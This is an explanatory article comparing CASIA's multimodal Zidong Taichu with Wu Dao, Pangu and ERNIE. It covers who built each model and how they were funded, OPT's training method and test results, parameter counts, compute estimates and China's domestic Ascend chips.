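# Zidong Taichu beside Wu Dao, Pangu and ERNIE in China's large-model competition

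## The four projects and who built them

Zidong Taichu is a family of AI models that work with text, images and sound together. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute in Beijing, launched the first version in July 2021 with Huawei, a telecommunications company that also makes AI chips. Three other Chinese projects from the same period became better known. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory with public backing, built Wu Dao. Huawei built Pangu, and the search-engine company Baidu built ERNIE, whose Chinese name is Wenxin.

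*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) includes all four projects in a survey of 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. The four can be divided into two projects from state institutes and two from companies, which partly explains how the builders got their money and found their users. The division is less clear in who did the work, because Zidong Taichu ran on Huawei's chips and software, and a government laboratory in Shenzhen helped to train both Pangu and ERNIE models.

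### Some terms

All four are foundation models, known in Chinese as "large models". A foundation model goes through one long training run on broad data, mostly without human labels, and is then adapted to many tasks. AI groups previously trained a separate model for each task in most cases. TMTPost's *中国大模型简史01*, the opening part of a 2026 history of China's large models, describes translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension as separate fields, each with its own data sets and methods. In 2020 the American laboratory OpenAI published GPT-3, a text model that could attempt many of these tasks from a short prompt or a few examples.

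Developers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion. They count training data in tokens, the pieces of data that a model processes as single units, such as words or parts of words. In 2024 slides for *多模态大模型的实践与思考*, a talk on multimodal models in practice, the CASIA researcher Zhu roughly described large language models as having billions to hundreds of billions of parameters and training on trillions of tokens, with thousands of processors running for months.

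Parameter counts can mislead when models have different designs. A dense model uses all its parameters on every input. A mixture of experts contains many sub-networks, the "experts", and sends each input to only some of them, so its builders can add parameters without a matching rise in computation. The largest Wu Dao model was a mixture of experts with 1.75 trillion parameters, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan was a dense model with 260 billion. Wu Dao's almost sevenfold lead in parameters therefore doesn't show that it was almost seven times as capable.

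A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data. The other three projects also produced or planned multimodal models, but CASIA centred Zidong Taichu on combining text, images and speech from the start.

### CASIA, Huawei and Wuhan

CASIA is the oldest of the four builders. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is directly under China's State Council, set it up in 1956, according to *歷史及公司架構* ("History and Corporate Structure"), a chapter in the draft listing document of a company that CASIA scientists founded in 2017.

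Accounts of when Zidong Taichu began differ slightly. *From Perception to Cognition*, a 2023 article on the website of MindSpore, Huawei's AI software framework, says CASIA started exploring multimodal models in 2019, building on its separate models for speech, text and images. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026) says Wang Jinqiao, who leads the work, started in 2020. Both may well be right if CASIA experimented first and decided to build a large model a year later.

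Wang ties that decision to GPT-3. He told the story in June 2026 for a profile by the business federation of Haidian, the Beijing district where he works, which appeared as Sina's *【企业风采】更懂世界杯！海淀全栈国产AI，你的专属球搭子来了！* (2026). Most of the industry had little faith in GPT-3 at the time, he recalled, but his team noticed that a single model could translate, parse sentences and pick out names. Xu Bo, then CASIA's director, led a successful bid for a project under the academy's plan for 2021 to 2025. The project was to build a multimodal model with 100 billion parameters on a "full-stack domestic" base. In 2021 CASIA merged its image, text and audio teams into one research centre. The profile is promotional, and Wang was looking back over five years. It is also inconsistent about the model's size, since Wang later recalls the bid as one for a trillion parameters.

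According to Science and Technology Daily's *图片、文字、语音都能理解 这个AI平台是“全能”选手* (2021), Xu said at the launch that "full-stack domestic" meant the computing hardware, the software framework and the model were all Chinese, and he spoke of the strategic value to China of holding the high ground in core technology. CASIA relied on Huawei for the Ascend chips and for MindSpore, the framework for training models on them. Wang remembers MindSpore as so immature that his team could hardly tell whether a line of code had run correctly.

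He also recalls that Ascend was the only option because supplies of Nvidia's A100 chip to China were restricted. This seems inconsistent with Ding and Xiao's list, which shows several other Chinese teams training on A100s in 2021. The all-Chinese brief had probably already settled the choice.

The partnership became formal on 20 May 2021 in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province. CASIA, Huawei and the management committee of the city's East Lake High-tech Development Zone, also called Optics Valley, agreed to build an open AI platform and a demonstration base for industry there. China Daily's *OVC to build national platform for new-generation AI tech* (2021) reported speeches from all three parties. Liu Chenglin, a deputy director of CASIA, praised the institute's research. Xu Yingtong, who headed Huawei's Ascend computing business, offered basic hardware and software and talked of upgrading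 industry with partners. Liu Jie, the zone's director, wanted a leading national AI cluster and promised good business services. The agreement gave CASIA computers and a place to try its models, Huawei a prominent user for its chips, and Wuhan a national project.

In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), who work at a security think tank at Georgetown University, interpret Wuhan as a test bed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. They point out that the partners' plan referred to "autonomously controllable AGI". The aims in the speeches of May 2021 were much more ordinary. Hannas and colleagues also describe support for industry as CASIA's original mandate, and they trace the more sweeping plan, a simulator of a whole society, to a separate institute that a group around Peking University opened in the same zone in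 November 2022.

Wuhan AI Research, the partnership's own institute, opened in the East Lake zone in December 2021. CASIA leads it and Wang directs it, with a planned staff of 200 from China and abroad. Some later accounts name it as a co-developer of Zidong Taichu without distinguishing between versions. Since it opened five months after the first launch, it must have contributed mainly to later work. Local backing continued into late 2024, when Hubei's science and technology department and the East Lake committee hosted the forum where the developers announced version 3.0 (China Daily, 2024).

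### BAAI, Huawei and Baidu

BAAI opened in November 2018, more than sixty years after CASIA, with sponsorship from China's Ministry of Science and Technology and from Beijing's party committee and city government. It was meant to bring together people who normally worked apart, from Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Zhang Hongjiang, its first chairman, had been a senior technologist at Microsoft and chief executive of the software company Kingsoft.

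This arrangement helped Wu Dao's researchers get computing power. Liu Zhiyuan, a language researcher at Tsinghua, later recalled that before GPT-3 his group worked on single machines with two or three graphics processors and did not feel far behind the rest of the world, but that after GPT-3 it did. Liu took a report on large models to BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, and asked for more computing power. He got approval within days, according to TMTPost. His group trained its first large Chinese language model on 64 Nvidia processors.

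BAAI dates the start of the Wu Dao project to October 2020. Jie Tang, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's academic vice director, led it, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*. More than a hundred researchers worked on version 2.0, which BAAI presented on 1 June 2021. Zhang compared a large model to a power station that burns data and sends out intelligence for other people's applications. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported from the launch that senior people at the laboratory believed they were in a race.

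Huawei had presented Pangu five weeks earlier, on 25 April 2021. Some reference works give July 2023, but that date belongs to a later version. Tian Qi, the chief AI scientist of Huawei's cloud business, complained that engineers collected and labelled data and trained a model for each customer's need, then often had to start over when the need changed. He called this the workshop style and wanted to replace it with something closer to industrial production, in which one pre-trained model would serve many settings. Huawei already had the chips, the framework, a cloud service and plenty of business customers who needed AI installed, but it lacked a way to avoid repeating the same work for each of them.

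Baidu had started earlier, in 2019, with ERNIE 1.0. Its engineers had spent years on search, and by 2020 the company had a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts about people, places and things, with more than 5 billion entries and 550 billion facts. Wang Haifeng, Baidu's chief technology officer, and his team wanted a language model to learn that kind of knowledge as well as the order of words. Language models of the time commonly learned by guessing single words or characters hidden at random. Baidu's engineers hid whole phrases and names, so the model had to work out from context which person or place was missing. Baidu continued to emphasize "knowledge enhancement" in its descriptions of ERNIE, along with a promise to make AI cheaper for industry to adopt.

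### How far the contrast between state and company holds

Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen is the clearest obstacle to dividing the projects neatly into public and corporate ones. The government-sponsored laboratory opened in March 2018 as part of the development plan for the Greater Bay Area, the region around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau, after Xi Jinping gave a series of talks on what technology meant for Guangdong. Its researchers share credit for PanGu-α, a Pangu language model from April 2021, with Huawei, Peking University and a start-up called Recurrent AI. In December 2021 the lab and Baidu jointly released ERNIE 3.0 Titan, for which the lab supplied part of the computing power. Both company projects therefore relied on a public laboratory at the most expensive stage of developing a large model.

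The state projects also relied on companies. CASIA depended on Huawei throughout Zidong Taichu, and BAAI included a model that Alibaba, the e-commerce company, had built with Tsinghua in its Wu Dao 2.0 release. The two state bodies overlapped too, since Ding and Xiao list the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a developer of an early Wu Dao model for images and text. Overall, they find that the Chinese government plays a much larger part in AI than Western governments do, often by bringing universities and companies together and paying for computing. They see BAAI and Peng Cheng Lab as part of a move away from ordinary research grants towards "big science", where the laboratory funds the models or builds them itself.

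The builders' stated goals do not distinguish them clearly either. At the launch of Zidong Taichu, Xu Bo said that large multimodal models would end the practice of training one model for one task. Tian had said something similar for Huawei in April. Companies as well as state institutes appealed to national pride. Huawei's researchers advertised a "domestic full-stack" for PanGu-α, and Baidu's stressed the Chinese chips and software behind ERNIE 3.0 Titan, although Baidu had also used Nvidia processors.

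Still, the projects were funded on different terms. CASIA won a project from its parent academy that required the all-Chinese base, so Wang's team had to use young chips and software regardless of the effect on its schedule. At BAAI, a professor with a persuasive report could get a cluster of Nvidia processors within days. Huawei and Baidu presumably paid for most of their work out of their own revenue, and they could justify the spending by what a model would do for their existing cloud service or search engine.

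The projects differed most in their access to customers. Huawei could offer Pangu to companies that already bought its cloud services, and Baidu had been running an AI business for years. BAAI had no such business, and some of the Wu Dao circle went on to build models at the start-up Zhipu, with which Tang was later associated. CASIA had to find users gradually. By May 2023 it had an industry alliance of nearly 70 members and trial uses in areas such as sign-language teaching, legal advice and medical imaging.

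Zhongke Zidong Taichu (Beijing) Technology, the company set up to sell the models, did not complete its registration until early 2024, two and a half years after the first launch. Wang is its chairman. The Chinese Academy of Sciences says the research centre at CASIA now does the theory, Wuhan AI Research does the engineering, and the company makes products. CASIA scientists had already founded another company in 2017, which reports more than 650 business and government clients.

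Zidong Taichu continued to receive public support after it entered the market. Haidian's government found the new company free office space for its first six months, then helped it find permanent offices. Wang told the district's business federation that being understood and trusted by officials mattered more to him than any policy. The company was still releasing models in September 2026, when Yicai's *紫东太初开源ZDTaichu5.0‑9B* (2026) reported a small open model for tasks in the physical world.

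## 2021: a model for text, images and sound

CASIA first showed Zidong Taichu publicly on 9 July 2021, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Xu Bo presented it through a virtual character called Xiaochu. When the presenter asked for a poem about Tiangong, the name of China's space station, Xiaochu produced four lines. It also identified a rocket launch in a video and described an astronaut in a picture as standing on a robotic arm. Science and Technology Daily took the demonstration as proof that combining text, pictures and sound improves a machine's understanding, but gave no test results.

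*OPT* (2021), a paper that CASIA researchers had posted eight days earlier, does report some test results. It describes a way to train one model on text, images and sound together. The name stands for Omni-Perception Pre-Trainer and is unrelated to OPT, the language model that Meta released in 2022. The model in the paper may not exactly match the one presented in Shanghai.

### The design of OPT

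OPT learned from 641,716 triplets, each containing a picture, a written description and a sound recording. The triplets came from Open Images, Google's large public collection of photographs. People had described several hundred thousand of these photographs aloud and then typed out what they said, so the "sound" in OPT is speech.

In one of CASIA's examples of such a triplet for Zidong Taichu, the picture shows a woman in light blue jeans sitting on a boulder by the sea, playing a violin. The text describes the scene in a sentence, and the recording is someone saying that sentence.

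OPT first passes the triplet through three encoders, which are networks that convert each piece of their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The text encoder works on words and parts of words, the image encoder on regions of the picture, such as the boxes around the woman, the boulder and the violin, and the sound encoder on short slices of the recording. All the embeddings have the same length, so OPT can put them end to end in a single sequence.

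A fourth network, the cross-modal encoder, then processes the whole sequence. It recalculates each embedding as a weighted mixture of all the others, using weights learned during training. After several rounds, the embedding for the word "violin" also contains information from the part of the picture showing the instrument and from the moment in the recording when the speaker names it. This is the main difference from running three separate models and combining their results only at the end.

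Two decoders turn the combined embeddings into text and images. The text decoder writes a sentence one token at a time. The image decoder predicts a series of codes, each representing a small patch of a picture, and another network converts the codes into pixels. OPT has no decoder for sound, so it can take in speech but not produce it. The paper leaves audio generation to future work.

### Three levels of training

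The researchers trained OPT on several tasks at once, at three levels of detail. None of the tasks required human labels beyond the triplets.

At the token level, the researchers hide small pieces of the input, and OPT predicts them from what is left. If they hide the word "violin", OPT can use the picture and the recording to predict it. They can also hide the part of the picture that shows the violin, or a slice of the recording. Language models such as the early ERNIE were trained to predict hidden words in the same way, and OPT extends the method to pictures and speech. This teaches the model which words, shapes and sounds go together.

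Modality-level masking removes a whole kind of data. If the text is missing, the text decoder has to write the sentence from the picture and the recording. If the recording is missing too, the task becomes ordinary image captioning. If the picture is missing, the image decoder has to draw the woman on the boulder from the description.

The researchers drop each of the three kinds of data independently with a probability of 0.3, and skip the case where all three would be dropped. About 35% of training inputs therefore keep all three (0.7³ / (1 − 0.3³)), about 45% keep two and about 19% keep only one. OPT thus trains mostly on incomplete inputs, which is useful preparation for practical use, where few pictures come with both a caption and a narration.

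At the sample level, the researchers replace parts of one triplet with parts of another, and OPT has to identify which parts still match. If they replace the picture of the violinist with one of a street market, the right answer is that only the text and the recording match. The other possible answers are that all three match, that only one of the other two pairs does, or that none do. This task makes the model judge each item as a whole, as a search engine for pictures must, whereas predicting hidden pieces teaches it about details.

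### What sound added

Sound helped most in a search test, in which OPT had to find the right picture for a description among many candidates. *OPT* reports that the model ranked the right picture first for 41.96% of descriptions when given only the written description, and for 57.06% when the recording was added.

Fifteen percentage points is a large difference, and a little odd, because the people who made the recordings also typed the text, so the two contain nearly the same words. The sound can't have added much information about the picture. A second version of the same words may have made up for errors in how the model represented the first, or a speaker's pauses and emphasis may have indicated which objects mattered most. A test with the same text in a synthetic voice would help to separate these explanations. The result also doesn't show whether the model can use sounds other than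 speech, for example by connecting the noise of waves with a picture of the sea.

The second test was speech recognition, which is usually measured by word error rate. This is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. OPT's rate was 31.35%, compared with 48.35% for Baidu's commercial speech service on the same recordings.

This comparison favours OPT. Baidu's service is a general product, while OPT was trained on recordings like those in the test, made in the same way for the same collection of pictures. OPT was also trained on almost exactly this task. With the probabilities above, more than a fifth of the training inputs include the recording but not the text, and in those cases the text decoder has to write out what the speaker said. A comparison with an ordinary speech model trained on the same narrations would have been fairer.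 An error rate of 31%, nearly one word in three, is also still poor.

OPT's transcription test is a better guide to the value of combining data, because it compares the same model with and without pictures. When OPT was also given the picture, its error rate fell from 31.35% to 30.24%, or about one mistake fewer in every 90 words. The small gain makes sense, since a picture of a violin would sometimes help with an unclear "violin", but most words in a sentence don't name visible things. So in these two tests, adding pictures improved transcription only slightly, while adding sound helped a great deal with finding pictures.

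### From the paper to Zidong Taichu

OPT never mentions Zidong Taichu, and the newspaper's report of the launch does not mention OPT. The evidence for a connection comes from the people and the method. Wang Jinqiao, who leads the project, co-wrote OPT. In slides from August 2024, his colleague Zhu describes the training of Zidong Taichu 1.0 as self-supervised learning at the token, modality and sample levels. OPT uses the same three levels, with the same names. A weaker clue is that OpenI, a code-sharing site linked to Peng Cheng Lab, lists OPT by its full title in a collection of models for Huawei's MindSpore, so someone adapted it to the framework that Zidong Taichu used.

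It seems very likely, then, that the first Zidong Taichu used OPT's method or something close to it, but OPT's scores can't be assumed to apply to Zidong Taichu. OPT was much smaller than the 100-billion-parameter model CASIA advertised, and it was trained on Nvidia chips. According to Zhu, Zidong Taichu 1.0 also used 900 million items of "weakly associated" images, text and sound, well over a thousand times the number of triplets in OPT's data.

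Weakly associated data are items that are related without one describing the other, or sets in which one of the three kinds is missing. Xu Bo said at the launch that the platform could train on any two kinds as well as on all three, which made data cheaper to collect and clean. This flexibility was probably a practical necessity, because people rarely record a spoken description of a photograph and also write it down, and a project that used only full triplets would soon run out of them.

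Xu said Zidong Taichu could also turn images into sound and sound into images, which OPT could not do. Zhu's slides list speech synthesis among its tasks and give a total of more than 50 functions. CASIA must therefore have added audio generation to whatever it took from OPT, but the launch report does not measure how well it worked.

Sources differ on the launch date. MindSpore and Huanqiu's *中科院自动化所* (2023), a news report based on Wang's account, both give July 2021 for the official release, which matches the event in Shanghai on 9 July. In Zhu's timeline, CASIA finished testing the 100-billion-parameter model in July, and the release appears to come in September at "HC", presumably Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference. That conference opened on 23 September, according to Zhang Yang's *华为云发布多项解决方案 首个虚拟数字人入职华为云* (2021).

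Both dates can be right. In July Xu presented a "platform" called Zidong Taichu, and the newspaper's report gives no parameter count. If CASIA was still debugging the full-size model that month, it could have presented the finished version at Huawei's conference in September. July is the better date for the first public launch, and September for a second presentation with Huawei.

### How the rivals handled images

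The other three projects built their main multimodal models of 2021 not around sound but around text and images, which they combined in quite different ways.

BAAI's Wu Dao had one model for matching pictures with text and another for drawing. Researchers from Renmin University of China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described the matching model, WenLan, in a March 2021 paper. They started from the problem that the words beside a picture on the web often do not describe it. Someone who posts a photograph of a cake with candles is more likely to write "make a wish" than "a cake with candles". A model that looks for each word somewhere in the picture will learn little from such a pair.

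WenLan has two separate encoders. One turns a whole picture into a single embedding, and the other does the same for a whole text. Training moves the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs apart, until pictures and texts with related meanings lie near each other in one shared space. Tsinghua University says WenLan was trained on 650 million image-text pairs, which is about a thousand times the number of triplets used to train OPT.

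This design also makes searching fast. A company can calculate the embeddings of all its pictures in advance and compare each new query with them. A joint encoder like OPT's has to process the query together with every candidate picture, which is slow for a large collection. But a joint encoder can relate a particular word to a particular part of a picture, and WenLan's design sacrifices most of that ability for speed and a much larger supply of data.

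WenLan could only find existing pictures. CogView, which Tsinghua researchers built within Wu Dao, could make new ones from written descriptions. CogView first converts pictures into grids of codes, much as OPT's image decoder does. It then treats a description and its picture as one sequence, and learns to continue the sequence after the words by predicting one code at a time. GPT-3 continues a text in the same way, except that it predicts words instead of codes for patches of a picture.

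Baidu came closer to joining the two abilities. Its ERNIE-ViLG, described in a paper on 31 December 2021, used one network to predict the codes of a picture from a text and the words of a caption from a picture. Baidu trained it on 145 million Chinese image-text pairs. It was the rival model most like OPT because it could both draw and describe pictures. It appeared almost six months after OPT and did not handle sound, but it was trained on over 200 times as many examples.

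Baidu had also worked on the shortage of matched data. *UNIMO* (2021) describes an earlier Baidu model trained on images alone and text alone as well as on pairs, and reports improvements both on tasks with one kind of data and on tasks with both. The idea resembles CASIA's use of incomplete sets, since both teams wanted to use the large amount of unmatched material.

Huawei did the least to combine different kinds of data in one model. When it presented Pangu in April 2021, the language model and the vision model were separate products under one name. In September it added a third, for drug molecules. Separate models suited the way Huawei sold AI, because a factory could adapt the vision model to check photographs of its parts without paying for one that also generated text. As CASIA's partner, Huawei could also point to Zidong Taichu when a customer asked about multimodal AI.

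### The claim to be first

CASIA and its partners have called Zidong Taichu a world first in several ways, some easier to defend than others. Xu's claim in July 2021 that it had made image-to-sound and sound-to-image generation possible for the first time was too strong. S2IGAN, a research system from 2020, already generated pictures from spoken descriptions, and other researchers had built systems that described pictures aloud. At most, Zidong Taichu was the first general model to do both.

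OPT made a more careful claim, that its model was the first pre-trained one to connect text, vision and audio for both understanding and generation. Including generation was essential to the claim, because a DeepMind model had already learned from video, audio and text in 2020, and Google's VATT had done so by April 2021. Both were built to recognise and match things and could not write captions or draw.

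Later versions of the claim add the model's size. On the MindSpore site, Zidong Taichu is called the first multimodal model with "hundreds of billions" of parameters. The Chinese wording means 100 billion, and even that claim is wrong if "multimodal" includes models that handle only text and images. Alibaba's M6 had reached 100 billion parameters in March 2021, and the far larger Wu Dao 2.0, which also handled text and images, came out in June. The Chinese Academy of Sciences now uses a narrower claim, that Zidong Taichu is "described as" the first model of that size to integrate text, images and audio. This version is plausible, but only because it includes audio.

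## 2021 to 2022: size, computing power and Chinese chips

CASIA advertised the first Zidong Taichu as having 100 billion parameters. By that figure, it was smaller than Huawei's PanGu-α, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and BAAI's Wu Dao 2.0. The table compares the largest model each of the four projects announced in 2021.

| Model | Parameters | Design | Training data | Chips | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
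| Zidong Taichu 1.0 | 100 billion (claimed) | Not stated | 900 million loosely related images, texts and recordings | Ascend | No technical report found for this size |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | Dense | 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text | Ascend 910 | Technical report, April 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | Dense | 4 terabytes of Chinese text | Nvidia V100 and Ascend 910 | Paper, December 2021 |
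| Wu Dao 2.0 | 1.75 trillion | Mixture of experts | 4.9 terabytes of text and images, according to press reports | Ordinary graphics processors and supercomputers | No clear paper on the largest model |

### Why the counts can't be ranked

PanGu-α and Titan are dense models, while the largest Wu Dao model is a mixture of experts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* that, as far as they knew, mixtures of experts had not yet outperformed dense models. They were not neutral, since they had just built what they called the largest Chinese dense model.

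A mixture of experts needs less computing power than a dense model of the same size. Tsinghua University advertised that one Wu Dao language model with 198 billion parameters needed only 320 graphics processors to run, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, used 10,000. A model of GPT-3's size fits into the memory of a few dozen processors, so the 10,000 figure probably refers to training, which would make the saving look larger than it was.

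Wu Dao 2.0 was also a family of models. Ding and Xiao's list of its members includes a language model, the picture-matching model WenLan 2.0, the drawing model CogView and Alibaba's M6. English-language news reports described it as a single system that could do everything from writing text to folding proteins, but the good results they reported came from much smaller models. Du reported BAAI's claim that Wu Dao's "sub-models" had beaten OpenAI and Google systems at matching and drawing pictures. CogView had 4 billion parameters and WenLan 2.0 had 5.3 billion, both well under 1% of 1.75 trillion.

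PanGu-α has a similar gap between its size and its test results, though its developers are open about it. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe training three models, with 2.6 billion, 13.1 billion and 207 billion parameters. They tested the two smaller ones on reading comprehension, question answering and common sense. For the largest, they give writing samples and a perplexity score, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Perplexity on unseen web text fell from 17.69 for the middle model to 15.59 for the largest, a fairly small gain for almost 16 times the parameters.

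The amounts of data are no easier to compare. A photograph can take up as much storage as a novel, so a terabyte of pictures is not equivalent to a terabyte of text. Cleaning also changes the totals. Huawei's team started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 after removing advertisements, duplicates, pages with too little Chinese, and documents with more than three of 724 "sensitive" words.

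Developers became less interested in parameter counts. Ding and Xiao date the change to 2022, when the British laboratory DeepMind used its Chinchilla model to show that more training data could help as much as a bigger model.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute combines the size of a model with the amount of data it learned from. For a dense model, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

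For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token.

For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ that Sun and colleagues report.

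Ding and Xiao say that Huawei stopped training the largest PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens. With 207 billion parameters, the estimated training computation is 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion, or about 5 × 10²² FLOP. On these figures, PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but used only about a sixth as much computation in training.

A sixth of GPT-3's compute is best taken as a low estimate for PanGu-α. The training settings in Huawei's report list 130,000 steps with 2,048 text sequences each and another 130,000 with 1,024, and every sequence has 1,024 tokens. The total is about 409 billion tokens, ten times Ding and Xiao's figure, and would put PanGu-α's compute above GPT-3's. The settings may describe a plan that the team cut short, but the report also lists 0.85 passes through 176 billion tokens of web pages, which alone is about 150 billion tokens. Zeng and colleagues call the model "under-trained"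 because its errors were still falling at the end of training, which could be true of either total.

Titan's total is even less certain. Ding and Xiao's table gives 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, but their text gives a figure more than seven times as high, based on 28 days of training with 2,048 Nvidia V100 processors. In the Baidu paper, Sun and colleagues use that calculation for GPT-3, to show how hard it is to train a model of that size. Their account of Titan's training gives no such total. If the table is right, Titan had been trained on only about 27 billion tokens. That is possible, since its developers say they tested it while it was "still in training".

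The survey's other compute figures need checking too. For the earlier ERNIE 3.0, with 10 billion parameters and 375 billion tokens, the table gives 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the rule gives about 2.3 × 10²², almost ten thousand times as much. Ding and Xiao also conclude that some Chinese models matched GPT-3 in training compute, citing Titan and the server maker Inspur's Yuan 1.0. Without the mistaken figure for Titan, only Yuan 1.0 supports the conclusion.

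There is no token count for Zidong Taichu to use in the formula. CASIA's 900 million items could be short captions or long recordings. If they averaged 100 tokens and the model was trained on each once, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters would take 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. At 1,000 tokens each, it would take ten times as much. Both figures would be too high if the model was a mixture of experts.

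### What Ascend and MindSpore supplied

The largest PanGu-α takes up about 750 gigabytes, and training it requires several times more memory than storing it. A single AI processor of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory. Huawei therefore had to spread the model over many Ascend chips and keep them all busy, which it did with MindSpore.

To divide the work among 2,048 chips, Zeng and colleagues cut the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four, and data passed through the groups in order. Within each group they split the parameters into 8 parts and the incoming text into 16, which gave each chip one piece of work (16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048). They also placed the chips that exchanged the most data in the same server, where connections are fastest.

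Researchers only had to mark in their code how to divide each calculation, and MindSpore worked out which chips had to exchange results. Huawei presented these functions with version 1.2 in April 2021. CnTechPost's *Huawei unveils MindSpore 1.2 AI computing framework that supports large model training* (2021) described MindSpore as China's first framework able to train models with 200 billion parameters. CASIA's planned model was half that size, so by the time it launched in July, Huawei had already solved the main engineering problem on the same kind of chip.

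Huawei had an advantage in making its own software work on its own chips, so Baidu's experience with Titan is a better indication of what an outside team faced. Baidu trained Titan partly on Ascend chips at Peng Cheng Lab, using its own framework, PaddlePaddle. Its engineers found the chips fast at large calculations with 16-bit numbers, but slow at small ones and at inputs of varying length, which are common in language processing.

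The engineers' first way of dividing Titan among the chips left the work badly balanced. After they rearranged it, 1,920 chips trained the model 2.17 times as fast as 1,568 had before, a gain of about 77% per chip from better planning alone. Early Ascend hardware could evidently train very large models, but its speed depended heavily on how well engineers adapted their software to it. CASIA had far fewer people for this than Baidu or Huawei, so Wang Jinqiao's complaints about the young framework are easy to believe.

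### Nvidia, Ascend and Sunway

Most Chinese laboratories avoided these difficulties by using Nvidia chips. Ding and Xiao found only 3 models out of 26 whose developers explicitly reported training them without Nvidia chips. Judging by the hardware in their table, the three are PanGu-α, Zidong Taichu and BaGuaLu, a 2022 project that involved BAAI.

BAAI's Wu Dao models mostly ran on Nvidia chips. CogView used 512 V100s, and WenLan 2.0 used 112 of the newer A100s for ten days. BAAI also had access to Chinese supercomputers for its largest model, with help from members who had worked on national supercomputing projects. Du credits this access for much of the project's speed. BAAI's FastMoE software could train a mixture of experts on either Nvidia chips or the supercomputers, while Google's equivalent needed Google's own chips.

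BaGuaLu used an entire Chinese supercomputer, the New Generation Sunway. Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2022) report in *BaGuaLu* that they trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. They also say the system has the "capability" to train a model with 174 trillion parameters, about the number of synapses in a human brain. Ding and Xiao's text wrongly describes this as a finished model, though their table is correct. BaGuaLu is good evidence that Chinese machines could train enormous models, but much weaker evidence that such models would be useful, since its main results are about speed and size.

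In 2021 a Chinese laboratory could train a large model without domestic chips, so independence from American suppliers was mainly a precaution. Ding and Xiao describe wide public anxiety about being shut out, partly because OpenAI did not offer its models in China, and pride in models trained on domestic hardware. The precaution became more valuable in autumn 2022, when the United States restricted sales of the A100 to China. Laboratories that had built everything around Nvidia then had to consider switching, and CASIA and Huawei had already done much of the work this required.

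Others followed later, including Zhipu, a start-up with roots in the Wu Dao circle. In January 2026, MindSpore's *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026) announced an open multimodal model that Zhipu had trained with Ascend and MindSpore.

### The Wuhan computing centre

PanGu-α used Cloud Brain II, the large Ascend system at Peng Cheng Lab, as the lab's *PanGu-α Introduction* explains. Zidong Taichu relied on the Wuhan AI Computing Center, according to MindSpore's article on the second version, *Zidong Taichu 2.0*.

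The centre started up in May 2021 with a capacity of 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷ operations per second, according to Hannas and colleagues. That equals the rated speed of 800 Nvidia V100s. By September 2024 the centre had 400 petaflops.

No computer runs at its rated speed throughout a long training job. If the centre managed half of it, the assumption that Sun and colleagues make for Nvidia chips, it could have done the following in 2021:

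| Training job | Compute (FLOP) | Time on the whole centre |
|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, at 40 billion tokens | 5 × 10²² | 12 days |
| Dense model, 100 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | 6 weeks |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 weeks |

The middle row is a guess, based on GPT-3, at what fully training Zidong Taichu might have required. Six weeks of training would have been hard to fit in before the launch on 9 July but easy before Huawei's conference in late September. This estimate assumes the chips ran at half their rated speed, which was probably optimistic for new chips and young software, but even at a quarter of that rating, training could still have finished before September. At the centre's 2024 capacity, it would take about a week and a half.

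CASIA didn't have the centre to itself, however. It served 270 users by March 2023 and about 300 companies by September 2024.

*PanGu-Σ* (2023) describes a later Huawei language model with 1.085 trillion parameters, trained on 329 billion tokens in about 100 days. Huawei needed only 512 Ascend chips, a quarter of the number it used for PanGu-α, because the new model uses only part of its network on each token and started from PanGu-α's trained parameters.

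### The 100-billion claim

So the hardware was probably good enough for the model CASIA advertised. Evidence that CASIA trained it is harder to find. Web searches return no technical report on a Zidong Taichu with 100 billion parameters. For PanGu-α, Huawei published the number and width of the layers, the training settings and how the error fell during training, so outsiders could check the parameter count.

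The nearest equivalent for Zidong Taichu is *OPT*, which describes a model trained on four Nvidia V100s. The model's cross-modal encoder has 12 layers and follows the standard BERT-base design, which has about 110 million parameters. Reaching 100 billion parameters from there means making the model several hundred times larger and moving it to different chips and software in a few months. Huawei's work on PanGu-α would have helped a good deal.

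The version that CASIA opened to users was much smaller too. In May 2023, MindSpore announced access to a model for images, text and speech with 3.8 billion parameters, about a twenty-sixth of the advertised size. Outside users couldn't use this model to test the claimed size, but its release doesn't disprove the claim, since developers often release a small version because a large one is expensive to run.

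In 2025, Hannas and colleagues gave version 3.0 of Zidong Taichu a "claimed" 100 billion parameters, the same as the first version. Either the developers kept the size while they improved the model, or later writers copied the 2021 figure.

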